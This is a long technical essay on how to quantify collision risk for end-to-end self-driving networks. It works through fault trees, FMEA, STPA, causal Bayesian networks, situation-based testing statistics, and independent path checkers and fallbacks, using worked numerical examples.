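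Sensor faults need more care than in the modular car, because a dead camera causes a collision only if the network drives badly without it. The tree therefore has an AND gate whose inputs are the camera fault and the network's failure to drive safely without that camera. The analyst multiplies the probability of the fault by the probability that the network fails given the fault, which requires no assumption of independence. The first probability comes from reliability data, and a team can estimate the second by covering a camera and staging encounters on a test track. Component analysis therefore still works up to the network's input.

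Separating the hardware from the network in the tree doesn't reduce the testing. The hardware accounts for only 0.1 of the 10 failures allowed in a million encounters, so the maker needs about 303,000 encounters without a network failure, compared with 300,000 without any failure for the complete car.

The network is also a single point of failure. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that often only 10% to 20% of basic events contribute significantly to the top event, and that a team can save a lot of effort by concentrating on those. This tree identifies only the network, so after a collision in heavy rain, it doesn't help engineers decide whether to collect more training data, move a camera or make the car slow down.

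The single-event tree is most useful for analysing what surrounds the network. It makes the lack of redundancy obvious and has a natural place for a checker and fallback. A reviewer can recognise a bad version by checking where the number for network failure came from. A number taken from a detection score has no known relation to collisions. Sometimes the analyst has entered the safety target as though it were a measurement, which makes the calculation circular. Another warning sign is a hardware branch with many carefully quantified boxes next to a network box that contains a guess.

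### HySAFE-AI and the internal split

Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker Nvidia tried to analyze failures inside the network. Their framework, presented in *HySafe-AI*, combines fault trees with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, the analyst lists the ways each part can fail and traces the effects forward, which is the opposite direction from a fault tree.

FMEA can produce real probabilities when the analyst has good data on how often each kind of failure occurs. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of two redundant amplifiers, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Experience shows that 90% of failures leave an amplifier "open", which is harmless as long as the other one works. Another 5% are short circuits that make the system fail, and the analyst cautiously assumes that the remaining 5% do too. Adding up the critical failures gives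 a probability of 2 in 10,000, a tenth of the figure from counting every failure as critical.

Nobody has such figures for the inside of a driving network. Pitale and colleagues list several difficulties with end-to-end models, three of which matter particularly for a fault tree. The models are hard to interpret, so an analyst struggles to define failure for an internal part. They are prone to causal confusion, in which they learn shortcuts, so good behaviour in a test may not show that the relevant part works. They can also have latent errors, which arise in the learned internal numbers and may go unnoticed until the model produces a bad path.

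The framework starts from a reference architecture assembled from generative world models, such as GenAD and Wayve's GAIA-2, which are networks that predict or generate how a driving scene will look. A text-conditioning part turns instructions into numbers. A denoiser refines random numbers in steps until they represent a plausible scene, temporal attention relates the present moment to earlier ones, and a planner produces the path. This is an odd basis for analysing a production car, since GAIA-2 generates driving video and doesn't steer a vehicle. An analyst of Tesla's system would first have to find out whether it contains a denoiser.

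For each part, the team listed possible failures and rated how severe they are, how often they occur and how hard they are to detect. Multiplying the three ratings gives a risk priority number. The team then chose a countermeasure for each failure and rated the failure again.

| Part and failure | Countermeasure | Detection rating | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser: hallucinations caused by quantisation (storing numbers with fewer digits) | Monitor that allows for quantisation | 4 → 1 | 252 → 63 |
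| Temporal attention: faulty reasoning about time | Consistency checks on the path | 4 → 1 | 252 → 63 |
| Training data: out of date | Continuous collection of difficult cases | 4 → 1 | 216 → 54 |
| Denoiser: hallucinated objects | Estimates of the network's uncertainty | 3 → 1 | 162 → 54 |
| Image-processing network: features degraded by quantisation | Training that allows for quantisation | 3 → 1 | 150 → 50 |
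| Planner: path breaks a constraint | Function that scores safety | 3 → 1 | 150 → 50 |
| Text conditioning: misread instruction | Learned verifier | 2 → 1 | 100 → 50 |
| Training data: corrupted | Data cleaning | 2 → 1 | 80 → 40 |

The analysis also found that the original design had no mechanism for selecting a safe path. In the tree before mitigation, an internal failure that makes the path unsafe therefore leads to the top event through OR gates. The revised design adds monitors and an arbitrator, which selects a path only if several monitors have verified it. A collision then requires the network to produce a bad path and the monitors to accept it, two events joined by an AND gate. The benefit depends on how often both happen in the same encounter. Pitale and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation could delay the car's response.

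The highest score falls from 252 to 63 only because the detection rating drops from 4 to 1, so the change does not show a fourfold reduction in risk. The product of severity and occurrence stays at 63, and it is also unchanged in the other seven rows. This is strange for countermeasures such as cleaning the training data and training the network to tolerate quantisation, which should make failures rarer but in the table only make them easier to detect.

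A more basic objection to multiplying the ratings is that they are ranks, like finishing positions in a race. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that multiplication has no defined meaning for ranks. The results can put risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. A military risk matrix ranks the weekly leak higher, although the frequent one loses 52.5 pounds a week. Hospitals use the same kind of score in radiotherapy, where *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) warns that statements such as "twice the risk" lack formal validity and that a larger product need not mean a higher risk.

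Krisper also objects that a better detection rating can greatly reduce the score without reducing the hazard. This objection is slightly too strong for HySAFE-AI, because a monitor that spots a bad path in time can prevent a collision. But an analyst can't tell from a detection rating of 1 whether the monitor misses one bad path in ten or one in ten thousand, and needs that rate to calculate the probability at the AND gate.

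If the analyst put the eight failures under an OR gate and divided the running example's budget equally, each failure could cause a collision in at most 1.25 of every million encounters. If the team can observe these failures only through the car's driving, proving each limit separately takes 2.4 million encounters. The failures also aren't independent, because outdated training data can affect the denoiser, the temporal attention and the planner together.

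The table is useful as a checklist that can prompt a team to test the effect of quantisation or notice that nothing checks the planned path. A bad internal split contains boxes that fail the four tests for a basic event, or risk scores that someone has converted into probabilities. AND gates between layers that share training data are also suspect. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that FMEA and similar analyses are futile if they become form-filling. This can easily happen when a network has dozens of named layers.

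### UniSTPA and mistakes made during development

An internal split seems more promising for jointly trained systems with named parts. *STEAM & MoSAFE* leaves applying its backward method to these systems for future work. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) covers them with a different kind of analysis.

UniSTPA builds on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts model a system as a control loop and look for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because the controller fails to provide it, provides it wrongly, provides it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or too short a time. This can happen without any component failing, so the method can handle functional insufficiencies. Conventional STPA treats an end-to-end system as one controller, much as the single-event tree does. UniSTPA divides that controller into perception, navigation, and prediction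 and planning. It also applies the method to five life-cycle stages: gathering information, preparing data, training, verification and deployment.

Kou and colleagues demonstrate it on a motorway driving function that can ask the driver to take over. They list 14 representative unsafe control actions, most of which occur before the car reaches the road. In one, the developers leave tunnel entrances, where the light changes sharply, out of the training scenes. In another, the training favours fast cruising at the expense of safe merging. In a third, a validator overlooks conflicts between paths in dense traffic.

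The next step is to look for causes. If the perception part is poor at detecting debris on the road, the training data may contain too few examples, the labels for small objects may be inaccurate, or the network may be badly suited to small objects. Each cause leads to a requirement, such as a dedicated dataset with its own labelling standard. If the car fails to get the driver to take over outside its operational design domain, possible causes include an insensitive monitor and a prompt that the driver doesn't notice. After a collision, these specific causes are much more useful to an engineer than a box labelled "network failure".

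UniSTPA requires the system's internal parts to be known, so Kou and colleagues restrict it to modular end-to-end systems. It doesn't produce failure rates, and they leave quantitative methods to future work. They rate UniSTPA "strong" and fault trees "weak" for learning-based systems, but they developed UniSTPA themselves. Their case study doesn't test whether a separate team using another method would have missed the hazards UniSTPA found.

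These findings are also hard to insert into a fault tree as basic events. The omission of tunnel entrances from the training data is a fact about a particular software release, so it has no rate of occurrence, unlike meeting a pedestrian at a tunnel entrance. The omission is a reason to expect more failures there. UniSTPA is therefore a good way to decide which situations to measure. Misuse would be easy to spot, because the tree would give a probability for something that was either true or false when the software shipped.

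### Replacing gates with a causal network

Driving conditions are seldom independent. Dense traffic hides pedestrians and confuses sensors, and rain often comes with poor light. In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) propose replacing gates with a method that can represent these connections.

In a causal Bayesian network, arrows run from causes to effects, and every node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for each combination of its causes. An AND gate is a special case whose table contains only zeros and ones. In one example, a fusion step that combines two redundant sensors misses an object 95% of the time when both sensors have missed it, and 0.01% of the time when only one has. A single cause can also have arrows to several nodes, so the network could represent the road spray that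 affected both camera and radar in the modular car.

The arrows make it possible to distinguish a cause from a coincidence. Gansch and colleagues invented an example in which a camera system misses 5.5% of objects. Their probabilities imply that it misses only about 4.8% of brightly lit ones, because bright light mostly occurs in sunny weather, when objects are easier to see. An engineer who looked only at the correlation might brighten every image. But with the weather held at its normal mix, bright light produces a miss rate of about 5.9% and medium light about 5.1%. Adjusting brightness based on the correlation raises the overall miss rate to 5.66%, while adjusting it based on the causal calculation lowers the rate to 5.39%.

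The method can also estimate how much of an effect comes through each route. In the example with two sensors, a miss is almost ten times as likely in dense traffic as in light traffic. About 82% of the increase comes through the second sensor alone and about 2% through objects hidden from the first, so engineers would know which part to work on. None of the data comes from a real perception system, and Gansch and colleagues say the method has not yet been validated on one.

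For the car with one network, the sensor and fusion nodes disappear from the diagram because nobody can measure them separately. Arrows then run directly from the driving conditions to the car's failure. With the states that Gansch and colleagues use, object size, occlusion, traffic density and distance have 54 possible combinations, and the table needs a failure probability for each. When conditions occur together, the diagram is a better choice than gates because it helps an analyst account for them, but it doesn't supply the missing probabilities. If experts have filled most of the 54 cells by judgement, the result is no better supported than a guess for the whole car.

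### Splitting the driving into situations

The remaining drawing leaves the network whole and asks when it fails. It applies to collisions the sum over classes of driving conditions that *STEAM & MoSAFE* uses for detector errors. Each critical encounter belongs to exactly one situation. If situation $i$ occurs $r_i$ times an hour and the car fails in it with probability $p_i$, then

$$\text{collisions per hour} = \sum_i r_i\,p_i$$

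*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) gives the same sum using each situation's share of all encounters. In the tree, an OR gate joins the situations. Under each situation, an AND gate joins "the encounter occurs" and "the car fails in it". The probability of failure is conditional on the encounter occurring, so multiplying the two probabilities is correct.

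In the running example, the analyst divides the 0.01 critical pedestrian encounters per hour into three groups. One group contains all encounters, day or night, in which the pedestrian is hidden until the last moment.

| Situation | Encounters an hour | Failure probability | Collisions in 100 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view by day | 0.008 | 2 in a million | 1.6 |
| Night | 0.0018 | 10 in a million | 1.8 |
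| Hidden pedestrian | 0.0002 | 200 in a million | 4.0 |
| Total | 0.01 | 7.4 in a million on average | 7.4 |

The car meets the target of at most 10 collisions in 100 million hours. Hidden pedestrians make up 2% of the encounters but account for 54% of the collisions. Halving the car's failure probability in these encounters would prevent more collisions than perfect driving in clear daylight. The single-event tree could not have shown this, and the analyst did not need to know anything about the network's layers to find it.

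A team can obtain the encounter rates by counting encounters in recorded driving. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) describes how to label recordings with tags such as "braking" or "leading vehicle" and search for the combination that defines a situation. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) includes the consequences of a crash as a factor in the product, so that a bump at walking pace counts for less than a collision at full speed. The running example counts every collision equally. Nvidia's Halos safety evaluation framework also begins with the operational design domain, which Nvidia examines for both malfunctions and environmental triggers.

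The calculation can also start from a tolerable collision rate and work out the allowed failure probability. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) does this for each road type and range of impact speeds. It assumes, for instance, that 10,000 hours pass between pedestrian incidents on urban roads where cars travel at 70 km/h. If the car can't meet the resulting limit, it has to drive more slowly.

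Slowing down also changes how many encounters are critical. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that exposure to a class of situations necessarily depends on the driving system. A car that slows beside parked vans will have fewer critical encounters with hidden pedestrians than one that doesn't, so rates from human drivers or another company's fleet may be wrong for it. The maker can count critical encounters with its own car, or it can count every pedestrian who steps out from behind a van on the car's route, whatever the car's speed, and account for speed in the failure probability.

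### What the situation split costs to prove

Proving the three failure probabilities separately on the road would take several times as much driving as testing the whole car. The rule of three requires 1.5 million clear encounters without a failure, which would take 187.5 million hours of driving. The 300,000 night encounters would take 167 million hours, and the 15,000 encounters with hidden pedestrians would take 75 million. All three kinds can be counted during the same driving, so the test would last 187.5 million hours. Testing the whole car against its target would take 30 million hours, or about 41 million to prove the slightly lower total of 7.4 failures per 100 million hours.

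Dividing the budget differently reduces the driving needed, but even the best division among three situations takes 90 million hours, three times as much as a single limit for the whole car. After $T$ hours without a collision, the upper limit on the collision rate is $3/T$ for the whole car and also $3/T$ for each situation, however rare the situation is. The limits for three situations therefore add up to $9/T$, and ten situations would need ten times as much driving as the single limit.

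Fortunately, the maker doesn't have to prove each limit separately. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, studied the equivalent problem for nuclear protection systems, which have to respond to several kinds of plant incident. If a system passes $n_i$ tests of each kind without any failure, the combined 95% limit, written here with hourly rates, is

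$$\text{collisions per hour} \le 3 \times \max_i \frac{r_i}{n_i}$$

If the system has passed every test, the failure probabilities $p_i$ can't all be large. At 95% confidence, the sum of $n_i p_i$ is at most about 3. The worst case within this limit puts all of the failure probability in the situation with the fewest tests relative to how often it occurs. A team can therefore minimize the worst-case failure rate for a given number of tests by distributing them in proportion to the encounter rates.

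For the running example, this means 240,000 clear encounters, 54,000 at night and 6,000 with hidden pedestrians. The total is 300,000, the same number needed to test the whole car without the split.

The split can save time because the encounters no longer have to come from ordinary driving. Meeting 6,000 hidden pedestrians on the road takes 30 million hours. If a dummy steps out from behind a van every five minutes on a test track, 6,000 encounters take 500 hours. But staging only the hidden pedestrians doesn't shorten the test, because the 240,000 clear encounters would still take 30 million hours on the road. On the track, they would take 20,000 hours, or a year for ten cars that each run 2,000 hours. That is feasible, though a few dummies on the same stretch of asphalt are a poor sample of real pedestrians. Simulation could add variety if its results hold on real roads. The split therefore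 saves time only if the maker can stage or validly simulate all the common situations as well as the rare ones.

The tree is also useful when the mix of situations changes. If the car moves to a district where it meets 0.001 hidden pedestrians an hour instead of 0.0002, the expected total rises from 7.4 to 23.4 collisions in 100 million hours, more than twice the target. A single failure rate from the old district would not have shown this increase. To cover the new district, the maker needs 30,000 tests with hidden pedestrians instead of 6,000.

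Bishop and Povyakalo show how serious a wrong mix can be. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests, only six of them in a class assumed to make up 0.2% of demands. The 95% limit on its failure probability is about 1 in 1,000. If the class actually makes up 10.2% of demands, the limit rises to about 1 in 25. Adding 300 tests in that class beforehand, a 10% increase in testing, would have kept the limit at about 1 in 450. Extra tests are therefore worthwhile for a rare situation that might turn out to be common.

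A team looking for faults may want a different mix of tests from one estimating a rate. Zhao and colleagues find that neither testing by situation nor accumulating miles is always better at finding faults. Suppose a team runs 3,000 tests and a fault makes the car fail in 1 of every 100 encounters with hidden pedestrians. If the team splits the tests equally, with 1,000 in each situation, it is almost certain to find the fault. If it uses the road's own mix, only 60 tests include hidden pedestrians, and it misses the fault 55% of the time. For a fault that appears in 1 of every 1,000 clear encounters, the road mix is better. The team misses that fault 9% of the time with the road mix and 37% of the time with the equal split.

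A reviewer can check a situation split by comparing its encounter rates with a separate count of all critical encounters. The situations overlap if the rates add up to more than the total, and some are missing if they add up to less. Even a small gap can matter. If 0.0005 encounters an hour fall outside the listed situations, and the car fails in them as often as it does with hidden pedestrians, those failures would use up the entire budget.

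The number of situations in the tree also needs scrutiny. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) sets a tolerable rate of harm for each type of scenario. Under such a rule, splitting one type into two doubles the total harm allowed, unless someone lowers the limit for each. A maker could then meet the criteria by adding situations to the tree, without making the car safer.

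## Adding independent checks and fallback channels

The car in the running example has nothing to prevent a collision when the network plans a bad path. A designer can add protection without working on the network's internals by placing a complete second channel alongside it. Usually, a checker accepts or rejects each path the network plans, and a fallback supplies another path after a rejection. A bad path then causes a collision only if the checker accepts it or the fallback fails. This adds an AND gate to the fault tree, as HySAFE-AI's proposed monitors would.

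### A rule-based path checker

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang et al., 2021) adds a rule-based checker after a planner trained on 300 hours of human driving. The checker rejects any path that the car could not physically follow, that breaks a traffic rule, or that comes too close to where another road user is likely to be. After a rejection, the system generates simple alternatives that follow the lane, such as holding speed, keeping its distance or making an emergency stop. It runs the same checks on these and drives the acceptable one closest to the original path.

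The team tested the system in simulation on 80 hours of recorded city driving.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With checker and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passiveness (much slower than the human driver, and behind) | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The checker and fallback removed 95% of the collisions. In one of the remaining collisions, the car was driving close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The checker had no rule about staying away from lane boundaries. The team also drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time.

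The 95% figure probably doesn't apply to a good modern driving network. A planner that collides every 11 miles makes many crude mistakes, such as cutting corners, that simple rules catch easily. The rare failures of a much better network are likely to be harder to catch.

SafetyNet's planner and checker also shared a conventional perception module. If that module missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian was absent from the input to both. The simulation took its road users from recorded perception output, so it would not have counted driving through a missed pedestrian as a collision. The test therefore measured protection against bad planning when perception was correct. An end-to-end network can fail at perception or at planning, and its output does not indicate which kind of failure occurred.

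### Two out of three, and Mobileye's version for paths

A common way to combine channels is two-out-of-three voting. Three channels each output whether the car should brake, and the car brakes if at least two outputs are yes. This works for yes-or-no decisions, but three channels may produce three different paths around a parked van, leaving no majority.

Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has a design for such cases called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, by its chief executive, Shashua, and its chief technology officer, Shalev-Shwartz, explains the design using the example of locating the lane. The Primary and the Fallback each locate the lane, and the Guardian judges whether the Primary's answer is valid. The car uses the Primary's answer if the Guardian accepts it and the Fallback's answer otherwise.

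Suppose each part fails with probability $e$, independently of the others. The Guardian fails when it accepts a bad answer or rejects a good one. The whole system can fail in three ways.

| Primary | Guardian | Fallback | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Accepts the bad answer | Not used | $e^2$ |
| Fails | Rejects it | Fails | $e^2(1-e)$ |
| Works | Rejects the good answer | Fails | $e^2(1-e)$ |

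Adding these gives

$$P(\text{failure}) = e^2 + 2e^2(1-e) = 3e^2 - 2e^3 \approx 3e^2$$

If each part fails 1 time in 1,000, the system fails about 3 times in a million. Two-out-of-three voting gives the same formula, because it fails when exactly two channels fail, with probability $3e^2(1-e)$, or when all three fail, with probability $e^3$. In both designs the smallest cut sets are the three possible pairs, so neither has a single point of failure.

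If two subsystems fail independently, testing them separately also takes much less data, because the probability that both fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) estimates that reaching a mistake probability of one in a billion takes on the order of 100,000 examples for each subsystem, instead of a billion for the combined system. Mobileye applies the idea by building one perception subsystem on cameras and another on radar and lidar. It multiplies the two miss probabilities to get the probability of missing a critical object, which also assumes independence, and it tests each subsystem against a much lower target than the complete one.

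### Mobileye's case against one large network

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue that training a single network on every sensor tends not to give the same benefit. Their mathematical example has three sensors whose errors are independent and occur at the same rate, $e$. Two are easy to learn from, and the third, which represents the camera, is hard. If a developer trains a separate system for each sensor and takes a majority vote, the error rate falls to the order of $e^2$. If the developer instead trains one network on all three sensors, its error rate stays near $e$ for about $1/e$ times as long as it takes to learn the camera task alone, which is 1,000 times as long when $e$ is 1 in 1,000. This is probably because the easy sensors already give the right answer nearly every time, so the camera would help on very few training examples.

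The example is synthetic, and real networks may do better, but it is a good reason not to draw an AND gate inside a network just because a camera, a radar and a lidar all feed into it.

Another argument concerns rare situations. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, imagine a system with 1,000 remaining faults, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours, so the system fails once in a million hours. To reach one failure in 10 million hours, the target Mobileye reports from its work with car makers, developers have to fix 900 of the faults. A million cars that each drive an hour a day would reveal about one fault a day, and the two estimate that the work would take around three years. This estimate is too low because the fleet takes longer to meet a new fault as fewer remain. The expected time is slightly more than six years, even if every repair succeeds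 and causes no new fault.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledge that nobody knows how real faults are distributed, and a different distribution could make the job much easier or harder. They also object that when the correct behaviour is rare, a network trained to imitate people learns the common behaviour instead, such as rolling through a stop sign. Reinforcement learning is partly meant to fix that.

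Mobileye sells systems that compete with end-to-end driving, so it has an interest in the outcome. But its own design includes a redundant end-to-end component that outputs control commands directly, and Mobileye does not expect that component to go a long time between failures. A fault tree can include a learned driver in that role because the safety case also relies on the other channels.

### How BMW reduces the number of tests

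The most complete public account of such a design comes from BMW. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the approval of the company's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. The numbers in the paper's examples are illustrative.

In one example, a stopped vehicle sticks out into the car's lane. The car encounters this once in 50 hours and is allowed to fail at most 5 times in every 10 million encounters. Showing directly that it meets this limit would take about 2 million successful trials. The design therefore has separate camera, radar and lidar channels. Each channel tracks objects and checks whether the car is keeping a safe distance, and the car makes an emergency stop if two of the three signal for one.

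Werling and colleagues illustrate the saving with a simpler case, in which the three sensors face 1,000 pedestrian encounters and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. If $n$ trials produce $k$ failures, the framework estimates the failure probability as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

This is the average over all possible failure probabilities, weighted by how well each fits the data, if all of them were equally plausible beforehand. A sensor with no misses therefore still gets an estimate of 1 in 1,002, and the other two get 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the vote fails with probability

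$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \text{ in } 100{,}000$$

Testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, so the redundant design needs a hundredth of the data. The difference grows as the target becomes stricter. For the limit of 5 in 10 million, three equally good channels would each need about 2,450 clean trials, about 800 times fewer than the 2 million needed to test the complete system.

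These are average estimates, and the saving is smaller at 95% confidence. For 95% confidence in all three sensor limits together, the analyst must assume miss rates of roughly 4, 6 and 8 in 1,000, which combine to about 1 in 10,000. Testing the complete system to that limit takes about 30,000 clean encounters, so the saving is closer to thirtyfold.

For the real analysis, BMW replaces "detects or misses" with the distance at which each channel detects the object, since a late detection may still prevent a serious crash. Engineers first run track experiments to find which conditions affect that distance. In the paper's illustration, 96 runs covering every combination of four conditions showed that the angle of the other vehicle mattered, which had not shown up in 100 runs that varied one condition at a time.

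The engineers then build a Bayesian network that links the conditions to the detection distances, the collision speed and the risk of injury. In each of 100,000 runs, a computer draws a set of conditions and a detection distance for each channel. It then takes the middle of the three distances at which the channels request braking, because the second request triggers the brakes.

In the example, the first result was a failure. The simulated car caused a severe injury in 5.6 of every 100,000 encounters, or 1.1 per million hours, more than seven times the example's human rate for all situations together. The main reason was speed, which lengthened the braking distance and delayed detection in all three channels at once, so voting among them offered little protection. The engineers solved the problem by limiting how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the neighbouring lane.

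BMW supports the independence assumption by using different kinds of sensor, training the channels on separately collected data, and checking shared software tools for errors. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that using different sensors reduces common causes of failure but does not eliminate them. Radar and lidar, for example, can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background.

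In the simplified design, safety in this situation does not depend on the software that normally drives the car, because the three channels can brake without it. An end-to-end network could in principle replace that software. The tests would then measure the sensor channels, each of which has a perception component whose errors can be counted. The channels would protect only against hazards that they can detect and that braking in lane can resolve.

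### The checker needs its own view of the road

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why adding independent checks tends to reintroduce perception. A system that acts in the world needs a model of its surroundings and of how things in them move. Engineers can write the rules of motion into conventional software and verify it thoroughly. But a check is useless if it relies on a faulty model of the surroundings, and only machine learning can currently build a detailed model of the surroundings on an open road.

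If an unmanned aircraft only has to stay inside a certain block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can check that it does. A car has to avoid moving objects, so its designer must decide where the checker gets its information about them.

The easiest way to build a checker is to reuse the main driver's object list, as SafetyNet does, but the checker then misses the same objects the driver misses. A monolithic network has no object list, so its designer doesn't have this option.

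Another choice is simple, conventional sensing, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking. Engineers may be able to verify it thoroughly, but it covers only some of the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories. They also cite tests in which the automatic emergency braking in current cars did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at intersections.

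A checker with its own learned perception could recognise more hazards, and sooner, so the car could respond more gently. But the checker would be as hard to verify as any other learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby consider whether diversity could make up for this. They accept that systems with diverse channels are generally more reliable than those with a single channel, but they see no feasible way to validate that the channels fail independently and no strong reason to believe that they do.

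Shared hardware is the most obvious reason for doubt. If the network and the checker use the same camera, low sun can disable both. Two teams can also unintentionally share errors in their training data, for instance if they use the same automatic labelling software and it regularly overlooks wheelchair users. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a fallback perception path that uses no AI, which removes shared training data as a cause of joint failure. But some scenes are hard for any channel. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a pedestrian thrown under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi and ask whether any test set would have included that.

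Running two copies of the same network doesn't help with such scenes, because identical copies share every functional insufficiency and comparing them reveals only faults. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of test drives in which the human driver had to take over. Faults accounted for 14% of these cases and functional insufficiencies for 69%.

Merging the channels into one picture of the road can also introduce errors. In the fatal Uber crash of 2018, radar detected the victim, who was walking a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never correctly predicted where she was going.

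Bloomfield and Rushby favour a layered design in which a learned system drives, a diverse learned safety system corrects most of its mistakes, and a simple backup that engineers can verify thoroughly makes last-second interventions. Nuclear power stations similarly have a limitation system that acts before an emergency shutdown is needed. The safety argument depends on the backup alone, while the middle layer makes the backup's abrupt interventions rare enough to tolerate. This argument is persuasive for hazards that the backup can detect, but for other hazards it depends on the learned layers and how independent they are.

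A checker with its own perception restores much of what a fault tree loses in an end-to-end design. For example, "the checker reports free road where a pedestrian is standing" passes all four tests for a basic event. A fixed rule connects this event to the decision to reject a path, and the event still means the same thing after the maker retrains the driving network.

### What it costs to prove independence

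Suppose the running example's network fails in 1 of every 1,000 critical encounters and the fallback always works. The car may fail in at most 1 encounter in 100,000, so the checker may miss at most 1 in 100 of the network's failures. By the rule of three, the team can show this if the checker catches all of 300 network failures. Collecting that many failures takes 300,000 encounters, or 30 million hours of ordinary driving, which is as long as testing the whole car as a single unit.

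Other numbers lead to the same result. If the network fails with probability $d$ and the checker misses a fraction $m$ of those failures, the team needs $3/m$ network failures and has to wait $1/d$ encounters for each:

$$\text{encounters needed} = \frac{3}{m} \times \frac{1}{d} = \frac{3}{d\,m}$$

The product $d\,m$ is the failure probability allowed for the whole car, however the team splits it between the network and the checker. A better network lets the team use a less reliable checker, but the team then has to wait longer for each network failure.

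An analyst who assumes independence needs only 3,000 encounters, a hundredth of 300,000, which is the same ratio as in BMW's example. Under that assumption, the checker's miss rate is the same whether or not the network has failed, so any 300 encounters without a miss are enough to show a rate of 1 in 100. Showing the network's rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 encounters without a failure, and the same drives can be used for both.

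The whole benefit comes from assuming that the checker and the network fail independently, and ordinary tests of the checker can't show whether they do. A checker might miss 1 pedestrian in 100 overall but 1 in 5 when the network has also failed. The car would then fail in 200 of every million encounters, 20 times the budget. Network failures are so rare that these extra misses would raise the checker's overall miss rate by only about 0.02 percentage points, too little for any practical test of the checker alone to detect.

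One way to justify the independence assumption is by design. The maker can give the checker different sensors, separate training data, different labelling software and a different development team, then look for anything the two channels still share. BMW does this. It makes independence more plausible, but it doesn't measure how often the checker misses in the encounters where the network fails. In the running example, that rate must not exceed 1 in 100.

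The other way is to stage failures. A team can easily feed the checker thousands of bad paths, such as a route straight through a dummy in clear daylight. This tests the checker's rules and its ordinary perception, but not whether low sun that hides a pedestrian from the network also hides them from the checker.

For that, the team has to recreate the scenes in which the network fails by itself. If it finds test-track conditions in which the network fails 1 time in 10, 3,000 runs will produce about 300 failures. At five minutes a run, this takes 250 hours instead of 30 million. The result applies only to the kinds of failure the team staged. If all 300 come from low sun, they provide no evidence about failures involving pedestrians who step out from behind vans, so the staged failures need roughly the same mix of causes as failures on the road. The team needs real failures to estimate that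 mix, but far fewer than 300 may be enough to find the main causes.

Disproving independence is much easier than proving it. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a team can gain modest confidence in independence and detect signs that it is absent. For instance, if the checker misses 3 of the first 30 network failures, it almost certainly doesn't meet the limit of 1 in 100. A checker that met the limit would miss 3 or more of 30 failures only about 3 times in 1,000.

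### False alarms and needless stops

A checker that rejected every path would never miss a bad one, but the car would never get anywhere. False alarms also cause collisions, because each one hands the car to a fallback that may fail. If the checker wrongly rejects a fraction $r$ of good paths and the fallback fails with probability $f$ when it takes over, the car's failure probability is approximately

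$$P(\text{failure}) \approx d\,m + d\,f + r\,f$$

Suppose the fallback fails 1 time in 1,000 and the checker wrongly rejects 1 good path in 100. The last term is then 10 in a million, which uses up the running example's entire budget even if the network makes no mistakes.

The fault tree needs a separate branch for collisions that the checker and fallback cause, because the formula covers only critical encounters, which occur once in 100 hours, while the checker runs all the time. If the checker examines ten paths a second, it makes 36,000 decisions an hour. Even one needless emergency stop in 1,000 hours means 10,000 stops in 10 million hours. If 1 in 10,000 of those stops causes a rear-end collision, the checker causes one collision in that time, which equals the car's whole allowance for pedestrian collisions.

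Two-out-of-three voting prevents a single false detection from triggering the brakes. If any one of the three channels could trigger them, a miss would require all three to fail, but there would be about three times as many false alarms as with one channel. Designers can also require several detections in a row before a channel reacts. In BMW's example, this requirement was the main cause of the braking delay, but the engineers kept it because the car would otherwise brake unnecessarily too often.

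Hanselaar and colleagues point out that stopping is unsafe in some places, such as the fast lane of a motorway or a railway crossing. Most of the checker designs they survey respond to danger either with a simple fallback, such as emergency braking, or by restricting the car's movements. Adding perception channels that can each trigger the fallback makes needless stops more frequent. Disagreement between two channels also doesn't show which one is wrong.

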